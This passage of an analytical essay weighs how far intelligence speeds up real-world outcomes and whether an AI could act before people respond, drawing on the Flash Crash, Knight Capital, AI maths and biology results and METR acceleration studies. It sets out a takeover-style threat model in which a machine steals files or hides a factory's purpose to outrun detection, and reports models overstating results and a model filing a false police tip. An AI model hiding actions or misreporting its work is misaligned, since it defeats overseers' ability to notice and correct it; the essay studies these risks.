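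But Kelly underestimated what existing data can yield. Protein folding was one of the problems in the scenario he mocked, and DeepMind's program AlphaFold has since learned to predict the shapes of most proteins. It learned from structures that biologists had already measured. People had failed to extract the answer from this data, which had taken decades of laboratory work to collect.

### Limits from chaos

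Some things stay unpredictable even with excellent data. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) discusses chaotic systems, such as the weather, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. Beyond about ten days, simulations of the atmosphere predict the weather less accurately than historical averages for the same place.

Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every day, so that after ten days it has grown about a thousandfold and the forecast is useless. Measuring today's weather a thousand times as precisely would extend the forecast by ten days, and measuring it a million times as precisely would extend it by twenty. As with random search, multiplying the effort by a given factor adds only a fixed amount. Physics also limits how precise a measurement can be, so better measurement eventually stops extending the forecast.

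Heninger and Johnson allow that intelligence may still help with chaotic systems, since averages are often predictable even when particular events aren't, and a superintelligence might find patterns people have missed. They also think chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate. This claim is more speculative. Single neurons can behave chaotically, but nobody knows how much that affects what a person does, and advertisers influence people without predicting anyone's exact behaviour.

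A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay answers that a clever system would look for plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things. In pinball, for example, nobody can predict where the ball will go after many bounces. This limits a player's skill, but *You can't predict a game of pinball* notes that players often improve by avoiding the chaotic part of the game. Engineers similarly build a bridge to withstand the worst likely storm instead of predicting when it will come.

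Another way to cope with chaos is to make frequent small corrections, as a cyclist does to stay upright. This avoids the need for long forecasts, but each correction has to wait for the result of the last one. Chaos can therefore limit speed even where it doesn't limit success, because steps that might have been worked out in advance have to be decided as events unfold.

### Amodei's list of limits

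Amodei brings most of these points together in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of an AI smarter than Nobel laureates in most fields. He rejects both the idea that it would transform the world in seconds or days and the idea that it would add very little. He would ask how much being smarter helps with each task, and how soon. Economists ask similar questions about labour and land. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots.

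| What limits the returns to intelligence | Amodei's example | How intelligence might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| The speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at a fixed speed | Experiments in glassware that replace experiments on live animals |
| Lack of data | Too few results from particle accelerators | Building a bigger accelerator sooner |
| Complexity | Three bodies orbiting under one another's gravity | Hardly at all, for long-range predictions |
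| Constraints from people | Legal requirements for clinical trials | Better trials, or places with less bureaucracy |
| Physical laws | The speed of light | Not at all |

He expects these limits to matter most at first and to loosen as machines find ways around them. He predicts that powerful AI will produce 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. By the formula above, that tenfold speed-up is possible only if waiting that cannot be shortened takes up no more than a tenth of the time biologists now need.

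Amodei bases such a low share on the history of the field. He thinks that more than half of all progress in biology comes from major discoveries, usually new tools or techniques, that are made about once a year. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could also have been made sooner. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes, and much of that delay was for lack of the idea rather than an experiment.

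CRISPR is a good example, but it is easier to spot a missed idea afterwards than to know how many remain to be found now. Amodei's list of discoveries also leaves out the ideas that looked equally promising but failed in the laboratory, each of which took time to test.

He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years in one year, because he expects a fixed delay. Both would mean progress at least a hundred times as fast as now. But if the longest necessary chain of experiments takes three years, a thousand such chains running side by side also take three years. Five years might then be enough for an enormous number of discoveries, while one year wouldn't be enough for any that need the full chain.

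Clinical trials are the most obvious delay. Amodei thinks they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect the benefit. The number of patients needed falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many. Regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and he thinks two months would have been enough. Better thinking shortens trials indirectly, by producing a more effective drug, but it doesn't shorten the wait to learn whether patients are still well ten years later.

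In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei writes that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the regulatory process. He wants regulators to prepare now for AI simulations that could replace some of the slow experiments. Kelly's objection still applies to the first such simulations, because someone has to compare their results with those from real patients before relying on them. Later simulations could then save a lot of time.

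Amodei's readers disagree about whether he gives bottlenecks too much weight or too little. One commenter on *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* asks how anybody could be confident that his bottlenecks can't be sped up or avoided. Teslo (2026), in *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, expects regulation and clinical trials to hold medicine back more than ever, and compares medicine with housing, which has become more expensive even though people have learned to build it better. When Teslo said this at a dinner, someone from an AI company replied that AI would soon be "hyperpersuasive".

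That reply applies only to delays that depend on people's decisions. A very persuasive machine might get a planning committee to meet tomorrow instead of next month, or convince legislators to change the rules for trials. But if a trial has to run until tumours grow back, persuasion can't make them grow back sooner.

In a footnote, Amodei leaves open whether intelligence is one general factor or a collection of separate abilities. His estimates don't depend on the answer, because he only has to assume a system that is very good at the thinking in each task and estimate how much of the task isn't thinking.

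### Harder problems later

In *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, Mukunda (2026) thinks the returns to intelligence will fall over time. Mathematics and programming suit AI because there is a lot of training data and wrong answers show up quickly. OpenAI's models took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which had defeated mathematicians since the 1930s. Cancer research, however, involves living systems that can take years to respond. Mukunda argues that people will use AI first where feedback is fast and clear, which will leave the problems where intelligence is worth less.

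The formula supports this. Suppose half of a field's problems require only thinking, and the other half require equal time thinking and waiting. A machine that thinks a thousand times as fast as people finishes the first half almost at once. It then solves the rest only about twice as fast as people do, even though it is as clever as before.

Like Thorstad, Mukunda argues that discoveries become harder to make as knowledge grows, and points to the same trend in computer chip research. The physicist Paul Dirac said in 1975 that second-rate physicists could do first-rate work in the early days of quantum mechanics, but it had since become very difficult for a first-rate physicist to do even second-rate work.

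A physicist commenting on *Superintelligence 5* describes how experiments on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, became harder. The first paper on it reported fairly simple measurements and earned a Nobel Prize. Some years later, a publishable experiment required stacking several flawless sheets, wiring them up and destroying the surface underneath. Another commenter estimates that the number of significant advances per scientist fell at least a thousandfold between 1800 and 2000, but blames the way science is organised, since nobody can read more than a fraction of what others publish. Machines that read everything could reverse much of the decline if that is the main cause, but not if the easy discoveries are gone.

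Mukunda uses the atomic bomb to illustrate the cost of turning ideas into things. Los Alamos, where the famous physicists worked, accounted for about 4 percent of the Manhattan Project's cost of almost $2 billion, while the plants that produced uranium and plutonium accounted for 80 percent. These figures measure cost rather than time, and cleverer physicists might have found a cheaper way to make the material, but they would still have had to build something.

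Mukunda's other historical case supports both sides. In 1903 Samuel Langley had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers', but his aeroplane fell into the Potomac River. The Wrights succeeded partly because they had tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel. As Mukunda says, they needed experiments. But the wind tunnel was also a clever way to reduce waiting, since it let them test wing shapes without building an aeroplane for each one.

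### When a machine could outrun people

Step 5 says that the machine would finish before people could respond. Let E be the time from the machine's first action to an effect that nobody can reverse. People need a time N to notice, D to decide what to do and R to carry it out. The machine outruns them if

E < N + D + R

Intelligence can shorten E, but not below the waiting time that remains. It can also lengthen N, because a clever machine may be good at hiding what it is doing.

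If stealing a company's files would take a human expert 20 days of thinking and an hour of waiting for programs to run, a machine that thinks a thousand times as fast would need about an hour and a half. If the company's staff read the security logs each morning, the machine takes the files before anybody looks. The same machine, with the same intelligence, fails if software blocks suspicious accounts within ten minutes.

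Suppose the same machine wants a factory that takes two years to plan and three to build. It finishes the plans in less than 18 hours, but the building still takes three years. Even a slow government could step in during that time if it realised what the factory was for. If the factory looked like any other, N could be longer than three years, and the machine would win without needing to think fast.

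Organisations can respond quickly to things they have prepared for. In Grace's example, a shop assistant stops a shoplifter at once because the chain worked out months or years earlier who should be there and what they should do. In effect, the chain decided in advance, which brings D close to zero. It has no such advantage against a kind of theft that nobody foresaw.

Defenders can use AI too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) expects AI systems to be among the best tools against AI that people build carelessly or use maliciously. But Amdahl's law also applies to defenders. If 90 percent of the response time is spent waiting for a committee, analysing the attack a thousand times as fast shortens the response by only about 10 percent. Letting software act without the committee would save much more time, but the software might cut off a hospital's computers because of a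 false alarm.

Amodei has become more worried about response times since 2024. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he thinks 50 million geniuses who took ten mental actions for every one of ours would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if they chose to. A tenfold advantage is tiny compared with the millionfold speeds in older arguments, so this danger comes mostly from the number of geniuses and the quality of their thinking. In his essay on policy, he compares legislators to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Congress can take several years to act, and he thinks AI could go from a toy to the country of geniuses in that time.

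By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he was calling for companies to slow down so that safety work could keep up. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Computer attacks involve few of the delays that protect people in biology or construction, so his fear about the internet can be reasonable even if Kelly is right about cancer.

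In November Amodei announced that for 14 days after training each model that is more capable than any before it, Anthropic won't use that model for research on making later models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the delay hopelessly inadequate. If the dangerous level is six generations of models away, as he supposes for the sake of argument, the waits add up to 84 days. Two weeks is long enough to run existing tests, and perhaps to call off the next step if a model fails them, but too short to design new tests for a danger nobody expected, let alone to pass a law.

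## Records of machines at work: how fast they acted and what held them up

Anthropic's two-week wait helps only against dangers that take longer than two weeks to arrive. Software with no general intelligence has already done serious damage to financial markets in minutes.

### Fast without being clever

In the Flash Crash, on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and then mostly recovered within about half an hour. *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), written jointly by staff from two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, gives a central role to one large investor's sale of 75,000 contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The investor's program aimed to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and it finished in about 20 minutes. The same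 investor had earlier needed more than five hours to sell as many contracts, using traders and software that took account of price and time.

The program was at least fifteen times as fast as the earlier method because it used less information. Other programs then made things worse. In one 14-second stretch, high-speed traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, largely with each other, but held only about 200 more at the end than at the start. The contracts' price fell by over 5 percent in four and a half minutes.

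Then the exchange's software paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to recover. Nobody had to notice the problem or decide what to do, because the exchange had written the rule in advance. Explaining the crash took far longer. The regulators' staff published preliminary findings after 12 days and full findings after nearly five months. US authorities took almost five years to charge a trader in London with manipulation that they said had contributed to the crash.

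The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how software at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, went wrong on 1 August 2012. A technician had installed new code on only seven of Knight's eight order-routing computers. The eighth still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders triggered it. The function no longer detected when an order had been filled, so it kept buying and selling. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

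From 8:01 that morning, an internal system at Knight sent 97 emails that mentioned the error, but staff didn't usually read messages of that kind, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Senior staff saw huge positions building up as soon as trading began. From then on, the delay came from finding the cause. Engineers tried removing the new code from the seven computers where it worked, which set off the old function on those as well.

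The unwanted positions went into an account with a $2 million limit, but nobody had connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. The positions grew to about $6.65 billion over the 45 minutes, or roughly $2.5 million per second. At that average pace, an automatic stop at the limit would have triggered after about a second.

Both programs acted faster than people could respond, which is all that step 5 requires. Neither had much that could be called general intelligence, so machines can act faster than people without steps 1 to 4. But both programs were already connected to a market where almost nothing involves waiting, and neither could have done anything outside it. They also didn't hide or resist being switched off, and Knight might have needed much longer than 45 minutes to stop a program that did.

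### Ninety years and 88 hours

Pure mathematics also involves little waiting, and it takes far more thought than selling shares. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered since 1934 whether a flow that starts smoothly can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) shows that it can, and confirms that the proof took 88 hours, from the launch of the first agents on 1 September to its completion on 5 September. Rewriting the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, took another 17 hours.

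The ratio of 90 years to 88 hours, about 9,000, does not measure how much faster the system was than mathematicians. Mathematicians did not work on the problem day and night for 90 years, and the agents had access to a stored copy of the internet, which contains much of what those mathematicians had discovered. Nobody knows how long a large team of people would have needed if they had started from the same point in September 2026.

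The token counts allow a better estimate of speed. A token is a piece of text, about three-quarters of a word on average. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while solving the problem, and the successful group had around 10,000 agents at a time. If that many ran throughout, each wrote about 41 tokens a second, or a 500-word page every 16 seconds, which is close to the 20 seconds a page that Amodei estimated in 2024. A single agent therefore wrote perhaps tens of times as fast as a person. The rest of the system's advantage came from having thousands of agents and from the quality of their reasoning.

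People also made some of the decisions. OpenAI first tried the agents on all the open Millennium Prize problems, a list from 2000, and on some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents then surprised the staff by settling a related question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, in about 50 hours. The staff decided that Navier–Stokes looked most promising, moved agents over from the other problems and gave them the Euler result. They later used another AI tool to collect each group's best ideas and pass them to the others. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

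Other people may even have influenced OpenAI's choice of problem. OpenAI began after hearing a rumour that turned out to concern Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had solved a version of the Euler problem. Scientific American reports that Buckmaster accused OpenAI of adopting the pair's method, and that OpenAI denied any influence. If OpenAI is right, its staff still learned from the rumour that a problem of this kind could now be solved, which is useful to know when deciding what 10,000 agents should work on.

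The 88 hours also cover only the problem that was solved. If a laboratory spends 88 hours on each of six problems, solves one and announces it, readers learn that the machine solved a great problem in 88 hours, even though the laboratory needed 528 hours of attempts to get that solution. OpenAI disclosed its work on other problems. Its agents wrote about 300 billion tokens across all the problems, more than half of them on problems other than Navier–Stokes.

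Even so, the agents took less than a week to solve a problem that people had failed to solve for 90 years. Nobody had to grow anything, build anything or ask permission, and an agent could find out that an idea was wrong by thinking harder or running code. The only long wait is for the prize, which OpenAI doesn't intend to claim and which the rules withhold until two years after publication.

### A day of searching and weeks in the laboratory

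Two and a half weeks later, Anthropic announced a discovery in biology. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes a set of enzymes whose genes sit beside repeated stretches of DNA, a layout that resembles CRISPR. About 950 Claude agents found it after searching DNA databases for 21 hours, according to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). That is nearly 20,000 hours of work, or about ten years for one person working full-time. A University of Copenhagen researcher says in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that the finding matched work his team had been sharing with Claude.

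At the time of the announcement, nobody at Anthropic knew what the enzymes do. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports that nobody knew ten days later either, and that human scientists do all of the company's laboratory work. Even if we count only the search and those ten days, the search's 21 hours make up about 8 percent of the time so far. A machine that searched a million times as fast would have saved those 21 hours, but the scientists would still have the same experiments to do.

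Some work in biology can go quickly. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* describes another project, in which Claude models designed small proteins that latch tightly onto a chosen target, as many drugs do. This work has usually taken engineers months per target. The models had 48 hours and up to 12,500 hours of processor time, enough to run about 260 powerful chips throughout. They could work quickly because other programs predict how a protein will fold, which let them reject most bad designs without making them. People still had to make and test the best designs.

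No comparable program can work out what an unfamiliar enzyme does inside a virus. The difference between the two projects therefore supports Amodei's view that simulations can avoid some of the waiting. It also supports Kelly's view that somebody has to do the slow experiments first, because the folding programs learned from laboratory measurements.

The comparison with Navier–Stokes is rougher. OpenAI used a different model and ten times as many agents, and mathematicians had already stated the question precisely, so we can't attribute the whole difference in time to waiting.

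Laboratory work also requires skills that are hard to learn from text. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) tested how much AI helps novices with this work. The study randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Four of the 77 people with AI completed a core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it, and the difference was not statistically significant.

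So few people finished that the trial could have detected only a very large benefit. When the researchers combined the results for separate tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a moderate hindrance) to 2.62 (a great help). The trial used models from mid-2025, which today's models far surpass. It is decent evidence that those models couldn't turn beginners into competent laboratory workers, but it doesn't settle what current ones can do. It also tested people who took advice from a machine, and a machine that controlled its own laboratory equipment might have different problems.

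### Research into AI itself

Step 4 of the argument relies on machines improving machines, and AI research is where people have measured this most closely. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They reviewed internal data and held about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures, which compare progress since October 2025 with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025:

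| What METR estimated | Progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers together | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks | About twice, though 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

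METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. On the main estimate, the rate has risen by 90 percent, so AI would account for about 70 percentage points of that. The data scientist Ben Lorica writes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation.

The twofold speedup in Anthropic's progress is the closest thing in the record to a multiplier, because it concerns how much a whole organisation achieves in a given time. But if Claude can write dozens of times as fast as a person and Anthropic uses it everywhere, why isn't the speedup larger?

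One possible answer is that much of the work isn't writing code. Thomas Kwa of METR discusses this in a LessWrong post, though he notes that some colleagues disagree with the post's model. If researchers spend half their time on code and the rest on other things, such as deciding what to try, then by the formula for waiting time, instant code would at most double their output. A reader of the post describes something similar at work, where people now test more product ideas but find good ones about as often as before.

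Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR observed no bottleneck or sharp fall in returns that would prevent progress from accelerating well beyond double speed. He also notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) confirms that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. The acceleration had also surprised people who follow the field closely. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz.

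"Twice as fast" also depends on the scale. METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Suppose a model's score rises by 10 points in one year and by 20 in the next. Progress in points is twice as fast in the second year. But if every 10 points doubles the number of jobs a model can do, that number doubles in the first year and quadruples in the second. It is much safer to conclude that progress sped up than that its speed doubled.

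Choosing better experiments would matter even more than writing code faster, because training runs take time however quickly a model writes the code. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested how well a model makes these choices on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments in every case, which separated research judgement from programming skill. The model was 2.3 times as efficient with the computing power used for experiments as the best attempt on each task among 24 experts.

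In a project with 10 days of thinking and 90 days of experiments run one after another, a gain of that size would save about 51 days, while faster thinking could save at most 10.

Jaffe and Sherburn also found that the models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. On that trend, models would have matched the best human attempts only three or four months before Opus 5.5. The models' lead might soon become very large, or it might stop growing once they can't reduce the number of experiments any further.

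Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested models on a harder problem and found less impressive results. Epoch asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence of an ability to invent one.

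Opus 5.5 is newer than the two models that failed, so part of the difference between the two tests' results may be due to better models. Part may also be due to the tasks, because choosing a good experiment for a question somebody else has set is easier than inventing a method when nobody can say what it should look like.

### When nobody has defined success

METR looked into this difference more directly in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's plot of "time horizons" in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR rates each task by how long people take to do it, and a model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, or an eightfold increase in a year.

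The time horizon measures which tasks a model can do, though people often read the plot as a measure of speed. A model with a time horizon of eight hours might finish an eight-hour task in ten minutes or in two days, so the horizon can't provide a value of L for step 3.

The update included more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America gives a likely reason for the gap. Developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which works well in programming and mathematics because software can check the answers. Rewarding a model for choosing a good research direction is much harder, because people may take years to find out whether it was good.

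This weakens step 3. If a machine designs a hundred tests in an hour and all of them are useless, it hasn't done a person's job, however fast it worked, and somebody at METR has had to read all hundred.

But "useful to METR's staff" is a high standard and partly a matter of opinion, and the standard models have to reach keeps rising as the easy tests become obsolete. TasteVal is evidence on the other side, because choosing experiments also takes judgement, and the model did it better than experts. So skill at well-specified tasks seems to have carried over to some open-ended work. It has carried over best where the goal was clear and the machine only had to work out how to reach it, and worst where the machine had to decide what was worth doing.

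The Navier–Stokes result fits this pattern. The agents found a proof that nobody had found before, but the problem already had an exact statement, and OpenAI's staff decided when to drop the other problems. A machine that depended on people for such decisions would have to wait for them, though perhaps not for long, since OpenAI's staff made theirs within four days.

### How long people took to respond

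A machine with poor judgement can still act before anybody notices. In July 2026, during work at Anthropic, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic described this and other incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026).

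Haiku 4.5 was far from Anthropic's most capable model, and filling in a web form takes little intelligence. The tip went unnoticed for two months because nobody was checking what the model had done. It did little harm because it was marked as spam, and Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. A more harmful action could have done serious damage in two months, even if the machine thought no faster than a person.

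People took even longer to establish that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days later, and by the time outsiders read about the July models, Anthropic had newer ones. METR could publish when it did only because Anthropic had given METR's staff access, and most outsiders would have needed longer.

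A case from October went better. Security researchers using OpenAI and Google models found and reported two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70 percent of websites use, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026). PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026) recounts that word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would be faster than the repairs. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

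Five days after the fixes came out, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026) reported that attackers had broken into decoy servers a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable. Nobody had reported a mass attack. Defenders had an advantage because people who meant to repair the flaws found them first, and did much of the work of noticing the flaws and deciding how to respond before most attackers knew about them. Site owners could also reduce the danger by limiting access, without waiting for a permanent repair.

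If attackers had been the ones using the same AI tools, they might have had the head start. The case shows that people can respond in time to flaws found by machines, but not how often they will. Similarly, the Flash Crash shows that simple software can outpace people, and the Navier–Stokes case shows that machines can solve a famous problem within a week. Estimating how often such things happen would also require records of the ordinary days when trading programs worked properly and of the problems on which thousands of agents made no progress, but hardly anybody publishes those.

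The missing cases matter most for response times, because an incident that nobody has noticed can't appear in any record. Suppose machines cause ten incidents, and people discover five within a week and never discover the others. The average time to discovery among the known cases would be a week or less, even though half the incidents were never noticed.
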